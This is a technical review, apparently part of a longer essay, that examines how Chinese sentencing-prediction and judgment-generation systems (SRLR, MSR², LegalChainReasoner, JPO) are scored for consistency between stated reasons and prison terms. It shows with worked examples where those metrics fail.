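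If a checker replaced *p* and *q* with the guidelines' spans, the equation would give an implied range. Jin and colleagues instead estimate the weights from past judgments. Their algorithm takes the cases in date order, predicts each sentence, and uses the error to correct the weights before the next case. The weights can therefore follow gradual changes in the guidelines or in practice. But they reflect what courts usually do with a factor, which is not necessarily what the law allows. The law gives some figures for these cases. Henan province's 2014 rules, for example, added up to two months for each further victim with slight injuries, three to six months for a minor injury, and one to two years for a serious one.

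The estimated weights are also harder to interpret than the equation suggests. To simplify the estimation, Jin and colleagues multiply out the brackets and give each resulting combination of factors its own weight. The algorithm does not require the weight for two factors together to equal the product of their separate weights. The estimated effect of a minor role, for example, may therefore depend on which other factors are present in the case.

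Jin and colleagues collected 4,305 judgments and extracted 82 features from the facts, the court's reasoning and the cited laws. They used fixed search patterns for standard phrases and a language model for passages that depend on context. In a manual check, the extraction had a precision of 98 percent. The data suit a consistency check better than those of most prediction systems because they include the court's own reasons.

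The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the true sentence. By this measure, the model beat six standard prediction methods by 3.98 percent for serious injuries and 1.3 percent for minor ones. Jin and colleagues also estimated that the true weights would score at most 95.13 percent for serious injuries and 83.61 percent for minor ones. Some error would remain because real sentences vary around the equation's result, with a standard deviation of about 9.2 months for serious injuries and 3.4 months for minor ones. The limit is lower for minor injuries because their sentences are shorter, so an error of the same number of months is a larger share of the sentence.

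This variation matters more for checking consistency than the gain in accuracy does. If real sentences with the same listed factors often differ by several months, then a five-month gap between a sentence and the equation's result in a serious injury case is hardly evidence of a mistake. Some of the variation probably comes from circumstances missing from the 82 features, or from faults in the equation, so it likely overstates how much courts disagree. Still, a checker that compares a sentence with a single computed term needs to allow some margin for this variation.

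### Using rules to find the level of seriousness

*Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues) takes the law from fixed rules instead of estimating it. Its system, SRLR (Sentencing Recommendation Logical Reasoning), covers the crime of causing a serious traffic accident. A language model reads the facts and identifies which of 19 elements are present, including the number of deaths and serious injuries, the driver's share of responsibility, drink or drugs, and fleeing the scene. A graph of logical rules, which legal experts derived from the Criminal Law and its official interpretation, then converts the elements into one of three sentencing ranges: less than three years, three to seven years, or more than seven.

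The language model only answers factual questions, such as how many people died. The graph applies the law, and a reader can trace which elements led to the range.

Chinese judges choose a range and then settle on a term. SRLR never calculates the term, and it leaves out the adjustments that lead to it. Shen and colleagues argue that systems which output a sentence accurate to the month don't reflect how judges work, because judges choose a range first, but that reason covers only the first step.

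Shen and colleagues tested ten models, all now dated, on 3,000 judgments. They compared SRLR with two simpler methods, one that gave the model only the facts and one that added a summary of the relevant law. The table gives the percentage of cases in the correct range for five of the models.

| Model | Facts alone | Facts and law | SRLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.20 | 81.40 | 92.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.03 | 92.13 | 92.17 |
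| Claude 3 Opus | 82.00 | 84.47 | 92.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.60 | 58.67 | 89.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.37 | 38.20 | 80.03 |

The table lacks a baseline for these scores. Of the 3,000 sentences, 2,468 were under three years and only six were over seven, so a program that always answered "less than three years" would score 82.3 percent. GPT-4o with the law in its prompt and GPT-4o mini with the rule graph both score slightly below that. The graph barely helped DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The graph may add as little accuracy to current models, although a traceable rule would still be useful.

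Seven of the ten models scored between 91 and 92.2 percent with SRLR, which suggests that many of the remaining errors have a common cause. One possible cause is that the graph leaves out voluntary surrender. The experts assigned each case to a range according to its final sentence. If a driver's conduct called for three to seven years but the court went below three because the driver had surrendered, SRLR would give the higher range, which would count as an error.

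The same gap would matter if we used SRLR to check a generated opinion's sentence against the range its stated elements imply. We would first need to add rules for surrender and similar factors to the graph.

### Looking up local guidelines

The Deng case comes from the tests of MSR², a system that looks up the law as it reasons. It is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and can search statutes, law books, past judgments, and 200 sentencing guidelines from provinces and cities. For Deng, it listed the sentencing factors and retrieved Article 266, which doesn't specify what counts as a huge amount. It then searched the guidelines, retrieved Hunan's rule on 50,000 yuan and the 40 percent limit for forgiveness, and reached a sentence of 36 months, the same as the court's.

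An earlier system, PLJP, running on GPT-4o mini, also cited Article 266. But it placed 50,000 yuan in the range of up to three years and recommended one to two years. That recommendation is inaccurate but fits the range PLJP stated, so a checker that accepts the stated range would miss the error. Working out the range from the amount and the local rules would show that the recommendation is at least 12 months too short.

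*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* presents the MSR² answer as making each step of the adjustment explicit, but the published reasoning leaves out some of the steps. The reasoning starts with a plan to set a starting point and a base sentence, then goes straight from the range of three to ten years to the minimum, without giving a base sentence or a percentage for the confession. Since any base from 36 to 90 months could lead to the correct answer of 36 months, that answer doesn't show that MSR² did the calculation.

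Its training doesn't require the calculation either. Eighty percent of the reward depends only on whether the sentence falls in the correct one of ten intervals. The other 20 percent is another language model's rating of how well the facts support the listed factors.

MSR² put 44.29 percent of sentences in the correct interval on CJO22, a set of 1,698 Chinese cases, and 46.18 percent on CAIL2018. Qwen3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning reached 37.63 and 41.84 percent. In a separate comparison on CJO22, the full system reached 38.40 percent at the last reported stage of training, compared with 36.22 percent without the factor reward and 35.10 percent with access to statutes alone. The factor reward and access to more than statutes each seem to help by a few points. But all three runs scored well below the main result of 44.29 percent, so it is unclear how much each addition contributed to that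 result.

### Where the calculation fails

An extraction error can greatly change the implied range. In the variation where Deng is an accomplice, a sentence of 14 months is possible. If the program misses the finding that he was an accomplice, it restores the 36-month minimum and reports the sentence as 22 months too short. This can happen despite the 98 percent precision in the injury dataset, because precision is the share of extracted features that are correct and doesn't count features the program missed. Even without omissions, if each extracted factor is correct 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five factors in an opinion will be correct only about 90 percent of the time.

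Programs can also pick up factors that the court rejected. Jin and colleagues give the example of a judgment that mentions the defence's claim of self-defence, which the court then rejects. A keyword search finds "self-defence" and records it as a mitigating factor. They added a language model to the extraction partly to handle such cases.

Factors can also overlap, which risks double counting. After consulting legal practitioners, Jin and colleagues treated voluntary surrender and confession as alternatives, and counted a guilty plea in court only if the defendant had not surrendered, confessed, or signed an agreement accepting the prosecution's recommended sentence. MSR²'s output listed both a confession and a guilty plea as reasons for leniency in Deng's case. If the plea was only his failure to contest the facts at trial, a calculator that gave it a separate reduction would count the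 same cooperation twice.

A correct list of factors still leaves the court a lot of discretion. In *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, Peng Yali 彭 studied theft cases and found that mitigating factors had less effect on prison terms than aggravating ones. A calculator that used the midpoint of each factor's permitted range might therefore produce shorter terms than courts impose. Peng also proposes that the guidelines fix the starting point at a single figure, which would make the check much stricter. With a starting point of 42 months, Deng's implied range would shrink from 36–48 months to 36–42.

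Some of the guidance on leniency has no numbers. The guidelines in force since 2021, as 罗 reported, tell courts to be strict about the size of reductions for organised crime, serious violence, drug crime and sexual offences against minors, and to make full use of leniency for minor crimes. So under the same 40 percent limit, a violent robbery would probably get a smaller reduction than a small theft, but a calculator would give both the same range.

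The formula also does not prevent excessive sentences when there are many aggravating factors. With a base sentence of 60 months and four aggravating factors of 20 percent each, it gives 108 months. Zhou criticises adding time for every factor. In his view, the facts of the crime should set an upper limit on the sentence, and the offender's personal circumstances should adjust it only slightly. If he is right, a sentence can match the formula's result and still be longer than the stated reasons justify.

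The level of seriousness may depend on details that a generated opinion leaves out. In 2016, China's top court, top prosecution office and police ministry set thresholds for fraud by phone or internet. According to 张 and 阚 (2016), in *三部门:电信网络诈骗价值3000元以上可判刑*, an amount is large from 3,000 yuan, huge from 30,000 and especially huge from 500,000. A phone fraud of 40,000 yuan therefore carries a sentence of at least 36 months. An in-person fraud of the same amount, in a province where huge amounts begin at 50,000, carries at most 36 months. A checker needs to know the fraud's method and location, and also its date, since thresholds change.

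Cases with several offences need a further step for which there are no percentages. Under Article 69 of the Criminal Law, a Chinese court that imposes several prison terms chooses a total between the longest term and the sum of the terms, subject to a cap. An appeal judgment by 周 (2020), *第 350/2020號*, describes a similar step in Macau, where the lower court had imposed 39 months for each of two frauds and 30 months for each of two others, and combined them into 66 months. The longest term was 39 months and the sum was 138, so a calculator that reproduced all four terms exactly would still leave a range of 99 months for the total. This difficulty did not arise in the tests of MSR², because its CAIL2018 data exclude cases with more than one charge.

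The Macau judgment comes from a system without numerical weights. Judges there choose a sentence between the legal minimum and maximum according to guilt and the need to prevent crime, and they don't have to list every circumstance they considered. The appeal court will intervene only if the sentence breaches a legal limit or a rule of common experience, or is completely disproportionate. We could still check an opinion against those limits, but we would have to invent any percentages ourselves.

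A guideline can, however, support a calculation without giving each factor a percentage. South Korea's homicide guideline, *살인범죄 양형기준* (2011), divides killings into five types and gives each type a mitigated, a basic and an aggravated range. For a killing with an ordinary motive, the mitigated range is 6 to 10 years, the basic range is 9 to 13 and the aggravated range is 12 to 17. If an opinion places such a killing in the mitigated range and then imposes 15 years, the sentence is five years above the maximum of that range. A sentence of nine and a half years is harder to judge, because it fits both the mitigated and the basic range.

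## Checking the sentence against the statutory range for the stated situation

A checker can avoid disputes about starting points and percentages by using only the statutory range. It identifies the situation an opinion describes, looks up the range for that situation, and tests whether the sentence is inside it. Shi and colleagues built such a check to evaluate LegalChainReasoner, their system for writing whole opinions. Unlike the accuracy scores, this check compares the generated sentence with the generated opinion's account of the crime.

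The system first appeared in a preprint in September 2025. What appears to be the final version, with the same five authors and a new subtitle, came out in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. For this version, Shi and colleagues added two newer models, a test on 120 cases from CAIL2018 and a discussion of the system's typical errors. The results of the check are the same in both versions and cover only the older models.

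### How LegalChainReasoner writes an opinion

The system first uses a language model to split each statute into "legal chains" with three parts: a premise (what the offender did), a situation (how serious it was) and a conclusion (the punishment). Article 266, for example, would give one chain for each level of fraud. The premise is always obtaining property by deception, the situation is a large, huge or especially huge amount, and the conclusion is the sentencing range for that amount.

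Legal experts rated 98 percent of the chains as accurate, and people corrected the rest before the experiments. Errors are most likely where a statute has open-ended wording. Article 266 also sets three to ten years for frauds with "other serious circumstances", even if the amount is not huge. If the chains left that out, a check would use a three-year maximum for a fraud that the law punishes with up to ten years.

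To write an opinion, the system takes the charge as given and selects the chains for that charge. It converts each chain into a list of numbers, adjusts it with a layer trained for that type of crime, and feeds the result to a language model together with the facts. The model then writes the reasons and the sentence as a single text. Training minimises

total loss = α × reasoning loss + β × sentencing loss,

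with α and β both set to 1. Each loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the words the real court used. The reasoning loss already includes the sentence, so the prison term counts twice. But both losses compare the model's output with the court's opinion, and neither penalises a sentence that contradicts the model's own reasons. A model that learns to imitate consistent opinions should become more consistent, but nothing in the training requires it.

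The data come from LAIC-2021, a Chinese legal AI competition. Shi and colleagues kept the 12 types of crime with more than 500 cases each, which gave 33,841 cases for training and 1,200 for testing. With Lawyer-Llama-13B-V2, an older model specialised in Chinese law, the mean absolute error of the prison terms was 16.98 months. It fell to 14.73 when the model also received the text of the relevant statutes, and to 13.54 with LegalChainReasoner. With a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the three figures were 16.75, 14.20 and 13.85, so most of the gain came from supplying the statutes. The chains made more difference for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model. The plain statutes raised its error from 17.29 to 18.88 months, while LegalChainReasoner lowered it to 15.41. In comparisons judged by a language model, LegalChainReasoner's opinions also did better than the others.

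### Three checks and a combined score

The check has three parts. First, a program compares the defendant's name in the generated opinion with the name in the real one. Second, it uses the legal chains to decide whether the two opinions describe the same situation. Third, it looks up the sentencing level for the situation in the generated opinion and checks whether the generated sentence matches it. The first two parts measure agreement with the court, and only the third measures consistency.

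The table gives the percentage of opinions that passed each part. AttS2S is a neural network for generating text, based on a 2015 design, and BART is a general language model from 2020.

| Model | Sentence | Situation | Defendant | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttS2S | 76.15 | 42.26 | 8.45 | 2.72 |
| BART | 12.22 | 65.27 | 99.50 | 7.93 |
| Lawyer-Llama-13B-V2 | 71.30 | 56.82 | 99.08 | 40.12 |
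| Lawyer-Llama with statutes | 74.39 | 63.18 | 99.41 | 46.66 |
| Lawyer-Llama with LegalChainReasoner | 78.49 | 67.20 | 99.41 | 52.39 |

All fifteen accuracies correspond to whole numbers of opinions out of 1,195, so the program probably checked 1,195 of the 1,200 test cases. If so, the number of sentences that matched their stated situation rose from 852 for the base model to 889 with the statutes and 938 with LegalChainReasoner. This is a moderate improvement, and 257 opinions still failed.

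The combined score is the product of the three accuracies. For LegalChainReasoner, 0.9941 × 0.6720 × 0.7849 is about 0.524, close to the published 52.39 percent. This product equals the share of opinions that passed all three parts only if failures on one part are unrelated to failures on the others. Suppose a model passes the situation check in half of its opinions and the sentence check in half. The product is 25 percent, but the share that pass both could be anywhere from zero, if the two halves don't overlap, to 50 percent, if they are the same opinions.

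The three accuracies put limits on the share of opinions that passed all three checks. That share is between 45.1 and 67.2 percent for LegalChainReasoner and between 27.2 and 56.8 percent for the base model. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures don't prove that LegalChainReasoner wrote more opinions that passed all three, although it very probably did. Counting those opinions directly would settle the question, and the program already has the data to do it.

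Another limitation, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the combined score treats its three parts as equally important. A wrong name is a serious error in a judgment, but it does not affect whether the sentence follows from the reasons, so the sentence column is more useful than the combined score for measuring consistency.

### How an early model scored 76 percent

The sentence column also has a problem, because a sentence can pass even when the opinion names the wrong defendant. AttS2S named the right defendant in only 8.45 percent of its opinions, yet 76.15 percent of its sentences passed, a higher rate than Lawyer-Llama with the statutes. The wrong names account for most of AttS2S's low combined score, which would have been about 32 percent with every name correct.

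AttS2S could do this because the check compares the sentence with the situation described in the model's own opinion, even if that situation has nothing to do with the case. Shi and colleagues published AttS2S's opinions on three cases: a robbery, a fraud and a misappropriation of company funds. In all three, AttS2S convicted the wrong person of fraud and imposed a sentence of 36 months. The English translations call the amount "huge" in one opinion and "large" in the other two, but all three seem to refer to the middle level of Article 266, which starts at 36 months. AttS2S may have learned a stock opinion with a sentence that fits its reasons, and reused it for many different cases.

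A sentence of 36 months is also unusually likely to pass. Under Article 99 of the Criminal Law, in China Daily's translation, "not more than" and "not less than" include the figure itself. For fraud, theft and misappropriation of company funds, 36 months therefore falls in both the lowest range, which ends at three years, and the next, which starts there. It is also the minimum for ordinary robbery. A program that always answered 36 months would pass for all of these offences except at their highest levels.

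Shi and colleagues don't report a score for such a program, so we can't tell how much of the 78.49 percent requires any understanding of the case. Mean absolute error, the usual accuracy measure, would not have shown AttS2S's weakness either. AttS2S had an error of 20.86 months, almost the same as the 20.57 months of Qwen-2.5-7B, a far more capable model.

BART, by contrast, nearly always named the right defendant, but only 12.22 percent of its sentences passed. Some of the sentences that failed may be lawful. The legal chains mainly cover the articles that define each offence, while the rules on accomplices and voluntary surrender, which can allow a sentence below the minimum, are in the general part of the code. A program that relied only on the chains would therefore count every lawful sentence below the minimum as an error. This probably doesn't explain most of BART's roughly 1,050 failures,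 but we can't tell how many it explains without a breakdown.

### Five opinions on one robbery

Shi and colleagues reproduce five machine-written opinions on the petrol-station robbery and label the sentence in each as consistent or inconsistent with the opinion's reasoning. The last column below gives the sentences that each opinion's reasoning would permit.

| Model | Reasons in the opinion | Months | Published label | Terms its reasons permit |
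|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttS2S | Fraud of a huge amount, confession, remorse | 36 | Inconsistent | 36 to 120 |
| BART | Robbery, accomplice, confession | 30 | Inconsistent | Below 36 allowed |
| Lawyer-Llama | Robbery under Article 263(1), admission in court | 60 | Consistent | 36 to 120, or at least 120 |
| Lawyer-Llama with statutes | Robbery under Article 263(4), admission in court | 120 | Inconsistent | 36 to 120, or at least 120 |
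| Lawyer-Llama with LegalChainReasoner | Robbery under Article 263, admission in court | 48 | Consistent | 36 to 120 |

The AttS2S opinion names the wrong defendant and describes a fraud that never happened, but its sentence of 36 months is consistent with its stated reasons. Fraud of a huge amount carries three to ten years, and the opinion gives only reasons for leniency, so the minimum is a natural result. The opinion also cites Article 67(1), on voluntary surrender, although it describes only a confession. Even if we accept the citation, the court could go below 36 months but would not have to. The label "inconsistent" is therefore a mistake if it refers to the stated reasons.

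The 36-month sentence is also within the range for the real crime, robbery, since 36 months is the minimum there too. Shi and colleagues remark that it came close to the court's 42 months by chance. This opinion shows why consistency can't be the only test of a generated judgment, but it should still count as a pass when scoring consistency.

BART's sentence of 30 months is below the minimum for robbery, but the BART opinion also finds that the defendant was an accomplice and cites Article 27, so the sentence is lawful on these findings. Shi and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a sign of weak compliance with the statute.

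The BART opinion may even require a sentence that short. The English text calls for "reduced punishment" for the accomplice and "lenient punishment" for the confession. If "reduced" translates 减轻 (punishment below the statutory minimum), as the contrast with "lenient" suggests, any term of 36 months or more would contradict the opinion. A prediction of 42 months would then match the real court's sentence exactly but be inconsistent with BART's reasons.

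The BART opinion is wrong to find that the defendant was an accomplice. The facts describe three men who committed both robberies together, and nothing in them gives the defendant a lesser part. The court cited the article on joint crimes but did not call him an accomplice. Yet the published evaluation marks BART's account of the robbery as correct because it mentions violence and threats, and then rejects the prison sentence that follows from the unsupported finding. Someone using this evaluation to improve the model would look for the fault in how it chooses prison terms rather than in how it reads the facts, where the error occurred.

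The base Lawyer-Llama opinion imposes 60 months, which is well within the range for ordinary robbery, but it cites Article 263(1), which can be read in two ways. In the published translations, a number in brackets usually refers to a paragraph, as in Article 25(1). If it does here, the opinion cites the robbery article and the label "consistent" is right. But Article 263 also has a numbered list of grave circumstances, and China Daily translates the first as "intruding into another person's residence to rob". If "(1)" refers to that item, the minimum sentence is ten years, twice what the opinion imposes. The citation would also be wrong, because the facts don't show that anyone lives at the petrol stations.

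(The robbery took place in 2012, before the latest amendments, but an older translation from China Daily gives the same two ranges.)

With the statutes added, Lawyer-Llama cited Article 263(4) and imposed 120 months. This sentence passes a range check whether the range is taken from the cited provision or from the conduct, because 120 months is the minimum of one range and the maximum of the other. A range check alone cannot detect the contradiction described earlier, a maximum sentence despite an admission of guilt, because that contradiction concerns the direction of the adjustment.

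The LegalChainReasoner opinion is the least problematic of the five. It cites Article 263 without a number, mentions the admission of guilt and imposes 48 months. It leaves out the weapons, which the court treated as an aggravating factor. Shi and colleagues found that the system often omits articles from the general part of the code, including those on repeat offenders and mitigation. When an opinion lists fewer factors, a checker has less to compare with the sentence, so a model that explains less could get a higher consistency score.

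### Labels that follow neither the opinion nor the case

The same problem affects the other two published cases. In the fraud case, the defendant took 620,000 yuan from three victims and the court imposed 138 months. In the misappropriation case, the court imposed seven months on a defendant who had returned the money and obtained forgiveness. Each of the three cases has five opinions, and Shi and colleagues label eight of the fifteen sentences inconsistent.

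Only one of those eight is outside the range that its own reasons permit. In the fraud case, the base Lawyer-Llama opinion describes the amount as especially huge, which requires a sentence of at least 120 months. It then imposes 96 months, citing a confession, the return of the property and the victims' forgiveness. None of these permits a sentence below the minimum here. A range check should detect this kind of error, which a reader could easily miss because eight years sounds severe and the opinion gives several plausible reasons for leniency.

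The labels don't reflect the correct range for the real case either. The 30-month sentence for robbery and the 36- and 96-month sentences for fraud fall outside that range, and the other five fall within it. In the misappropriation case, for example, BART described the amount as huge and imposed 36 months. This sentence is labeled inconsistent with both the reasoning and the actual range. But it fits both, because Article 272 sets three to seven years for a huge amount and up to three years for the lower amount that the court found.

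The labels may also reflect distance from the court's sentence, or the error in the level of seriousness. The 48-month robbery opinion, for instance, gets credit for being the closest to the court's 42 months, which is a matter of accuracy. Shi and colleagues don't say whether a person or the program assigned the labels. All three AttS2S sentences are labeled "inconsistent", although the program passed about three quarters of that model's sentences overall. Three selected examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the labels and the program used different standards.

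If so, the errors in the labels don't directly affect the 71.30 and 78.49 percent figures. But those figures still need validation, and Shi and colleagues don't report comparing the program's decisions with a lawyer's. A lawyer could check the sentences in a random sample of a few hundred opinions against the reasons each opinion states, which would show how often the program rejects a lawful sentence or accepts an unlawful one.

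### What the range can catch

A range check works best when a model chooses a sentence from the wrong level of the offence, as with the 96-month fraud sentence. It can be applied even to opinions that don't disclose a base sentence or percentages. For the check to be fair, the program has to include the rules that permit sentences below the minimum and count the ends of each range as within it.

The check also has to identify the situation correctly. The published notes on the petrol-station case list "multiple instances" among the court's reasons, because the men robbed two stations. Article 263(4) covers robbery committed "several times", and a program could easily match the two phrases. It would then apply the 120-month minimum and reject the real court's sentence as 78 months too short. "Several times" means at least three robberies, but that threshold comes from outside the article,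 so a chain built only from the article's text would not contain it.

Even with all of this in place, the check is weak for an offence like ordinary robbery. Any of the 85 whole-month sentences from 36 to 120 months passes. A model could ignore the weapons or the admission of guilt, or add a year for the weapons and subtract two for the admission, and the sentence would usually stay within the range. The 48-month opinion would still pass if the model changed the term to 110 months. That term would be very hard to justify with a single mitigating factor and a starting point of three to six years, as in the 2014 guidelines, even with some increase for the second robbery.

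The check is also much more sensitive to understatement than to overstatement here, because the court's 42 months is only six months above the minimum but 78 months below the maximum. A model that understated the sentence by seven months would fail, but one that overstated it by six years would pass, even though that error is far worse for the defendant.

Narrower ranges make the check stricter, but it can still miss large differences between sentences. For the lowest level of misappropriation, a prison term can run from six to 36 months. Six months is the shortest term of ordinary imprisonment allowed in China Daily's translation of the code. The court in the published case imposed seven months, so a model could give the same reasons, output a sentence five times as long (35 months), and still pass.

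## Scoring the sentence by what is usual for the charge

A checker can catch a sentence that is lawful but five times too long by comparing it with the sentences courts usually impose for the same charge. This idea is familiar in China. Bai Jianjun (白 2010) argued in *裸刑均值的意义* that the benchmark should be the average of the sentences courts actually impose. In more than 70,000 decisions from 77 courts, Bai found that sentences were well below the middle of the statutory range, so the average contains information that the range doesn't.

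Some Chinese courts have software that makes this kind of comparison. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that alerts a judge's superiors when a judgment differs greatly from those in similar cases, mainly to monitor sentencing. Luo (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify such differences to the court's leadership before proceeding. Luo criticises this as a presumption against independent reasoning, but the judge can at least give a reason for an unusual sentence.

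Juris Policy Optimization (JPO), a training method that Kang and colleagues published in August 2026, applies a similar comparison to language models. The comparison is part of both the training reward and a score called Full-Chain Consistency. Despite its name, this score does not account for the aggravating and mitigating factors in a model's output.

### Four written steps and three links

A model trained with JPO writes its reasoning in four steps. It extracts the key facts, identifies the articles that apply, determines the charge and predicts the sentence. It then repeats the articles, charge and sentence in a short answer block that a program can read. Kang and colleagues score each of the three links between consecutive steps from 0 to 1.

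The link from facts to articles uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that estimates how probable each article is from the words in the facts. It multiplies how common the article is by how often each word occurs in cases under that article, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

*P*(*a* | *F*) = *P*(*a*) Π *P*(*f* | *a*) / Σ *P*(*a*′) Π *P*(*f* | *a*′).

Here *F* is the facts, *f* is one word in them, *a* is the article in question, and the sum runs over every article *a*′. If the model cites *n* articles, their average probability is the score for the link:

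fact-to-article score = (1/*n*) Σ *P*(*a* | *F*).

Because the probabilities of all articles sum to 1, an answer that cites two articles can't score more than 0.5 on this link, even if both are right.

The link from articles to charges uses a table of associations. *D*(*a*, *c*) is 2 if article *a* directly governs charge *c*, 1 if it is indirectly relevant, and 0 otherwise. For each cited article, the program takes the strongest association with any of the predicted charges, then divides the total by the highest possible total:

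article-to-charge score = Σ max *D*(*a*, *c*) / (2*n*).

A robbery conviction that cites only Article 263 scores 2/2 = 1. If it also cited an indirectly relevant article, it would score 3/4.

For the link from charge to sentence, Kang and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation of the sentences for each charge in the training data. They use these to draw a normal distribution, or bell curve, and cut it off at the shortest and longest sentences observed. If *p*(*s* | *c*) is the height of the curve for charge *c* at a sentence of *s* months, then for one charge

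charge-to-sentence score = *p*(*s* | *c*) / (greatest height of the curve for *c*).

If there are several charges, the program averages the result over them. Full-Chain Consistency is the plain average of the three links:

Full-Chain Consistency = (fact-to-article + article-to-charge + charge-to-sentence) / 3.

An answer with full marks on the first two links therefore gets at least 0.67 overall, whatever its sentence.

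### The same score for any set of factors

The charge-to-sentence formula becomes much simpler when there is only one charge. Let μ be the mean sentence for the charge, σ the standard deviation, and *L* and *U* the shortest and longest sentences observed. The height of the curve is

*p*(*s* | *c*) = φ((*s* − μ)/σ) / (σ[Φ((*U* − μ)/σ) − Φ((*L* − μ)/σ)]),

where φ(*z*) = exp(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. The denominator adjusts for the parts of the curve that the cut-offs remove. It doesn't depend on *s*, so it cancels when we divide the height at the model's sentence by the greatest height.

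If the mean is between *L* and *U*, as the mean of a set of sentences always is, the curve is highest there. The numerator at that point is φ(0) = 1/√(2π), which also cancels. For any sentence from *L* to *U*, this leaves

charge-to-sentence score = exp(−(*s* − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Outside that range the height of the curve, and so the score, is 0.

In an invented example, robbery sentences have a mean of 60 months and a standard deviation of 20 months. A sentence of 42 months is 18 months below the mean, so it scores exp(−324/800) ≈ 0.67. The score depends only on the charge and the number of months, so it is 0.67 whatever factors the opinion states. The table applies the same curve to six invented opinions and assumes that all their sentences are within the observed range.

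| Reasons in the opinion | Months | Do the reasons permit the sentence? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robbery, weapons, admission in court | 42 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Robbery that caused a death, admission in court | 42 | No, the minimum is 120 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary robbery, accomplice | 30 | Yes | 0.32 |
| Ordinary robbery, admission in court only | 30 | No, the minimum is 36 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary robbery, accomplice who is to be sentenced below the minimum | 60 | No, it must be under 36 | 1.00 |
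| Robbery that caused a death, admission in court | 130 | Yes | 0.002 |

The highest score goes to a sentence that contradicts its stated reasons, and the lowest goes to one that follows from them. The 130-month sentence scores poorly because each charge has only one curve, so robberies that caused a death are scored against the same mean as ordinary robberies. Intentional injury has the same problem, because the charge covers both minor injuries, which carry up to three years, and serious ones, which usually carry three to ten.

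A bell curve is also symmetrical, but the distribution of sentences often is not. In JPO-Dataset, a collection of Chinese judgments from 2024 to 2026 built by Kang and colleagues, the mean sentence is 14 months and the median is 7. Those figures cover all charges together. Suppose a single charge had the same mean and median because 80 percent of defendants received 7 months and 20 percent received 42. The standard deviation would also be 14 months. A sentence of 14 months would then score 1, although no court had imposed it. The usual sentence of 7 months would score 0.88, and 42 months would score 0.14.

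A program that always gave the mean sentence for the charge would get full marks on this link without using any other information about the case. The courts' own sentences would score lower, because cases differ and many sentences are rightly some distance from the mean. If sentences for a charge followed the bell curve, and we ignore the cut-offs, the courts' average score would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kang and colleagues don't report the Full-Chain score of the courts' judgments, so we don't know how high a good model should score. A model that scored far above the courts on this link would probably be varying its sentences too little.

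### Written reasons that don't affect the score

Kang and colleagues created the training examples with instructions whose fourth step requires the model to state the statutory range, choose a base sentence within it, and then adjust that sentence for the circumstances. These written steps make the text easier to check than most real judgments, but they don't affect the link scores, which the program calculates from the answer block.

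In one published example, a man named Li pushed a neighbour during a dispute about drainage pipes, and the neighbour's leg broke. The model's response sets the base sentence at about one year, cites voluntary surrender under Article 67 as a reason for leniency, and ends with 10 months. The court imposed 12 months. The model's reduction is consistent with its stated reasoning, at least in direction. If the model had given 20 months after the same reasoning, the sentence would have contradicted that reasoning, but the score would have depended only on how far 20 months is from the mean sentence for intentional injury.

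The published case facts don't mention a surrender, so the model seems to have invented its only mitigating factor. None of the three links would detect this. The answer block cites only Article 234, on intentional injury, although the reasoning also relies on Article 67.

The court's articles in the dataset likewise include only Article 234. Kang and colleagues broadly followed the procedure in *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), which removed the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law because they don't relate to specific charges. Those articles include the rules on accomplices and voluntary surrender. If JPO-Dataset leaves them out too, as this example suggests, the fact-to-article link can't distinguish a model that applies those rules correctly from one that ignores them.

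### Training on the score

JPO trains a model in two stages. In the first, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, receives each case together with the court's judgment and writes a four-step explanation of how to get from one to the other. The smaller model learns to reproduce these explanations and the court's outcome for 239,515 cases. This is supervised training. The second stage is reinforcement learning on another 9,691 cases, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward is

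reward = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency.

The accuracy part combines scores for the articles, charge, sentence and answer format. For articles and charges, it multiplies the share of predictions that are correct by the share of correct answers that the model predicted. For the sentence, it uses the exponential score described earlier. The structure part rewards including all four steps and discourages very short ones. The consistency part is the average of the three links, which is the Full-Chain score.

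The links also affect which words in an answer the training changes most. A high charge-to-sentence score strengthens the update to the words of the sentencing step when the answer earns a better reward than the model's other attempts, and reduces the penalty on those words when it earns a worse one. Training therefore favors typical sentences in both cases.

With Qwen2.5-7B, Full-Chain Consistency on 20,396 test cases was 0.681 after supervised training and 0.806 after JPO. The sentence score, which measures accuracy, rose from 0.422 to 0.551. A model would get a sentence score of 0.422 if every sentence were off by about 29 percent, and 0.551 if every sentence were off by about 20 percent. JPO also raised Full-Chain Consistency from 0.655 to 0.774 on CAIL2018 and from 0.628 to 0.741 on LawBench, neither of which Kang and colleagues used for training.

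They tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model of the same generation. The comparison includes two other methods for training legal reasoning. *LegalΔ* (2025) takes reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 and then refines it with rewards for coherent structure and legal content. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2026) turns court judgments into trees of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions, and grades a model's reasoning against them. (Kang and colleagues credit the second method to a different paper, so it isn't certain which version they ran.)

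| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Sentence score | Full-Chain Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.391 | 0.622 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone | 0.454 | 0.678 |
| LegalΔ | 0.479 | 0.703 |
| Issue Tree Rubrics | 0.488 | 0.721 |
| JPO | 0.536 | 0.791 |
| JPO without the consistency reward | 0.481 | 0.682 |
| JPO without the charge-to-sentence link | 0.497 | 0.763 |

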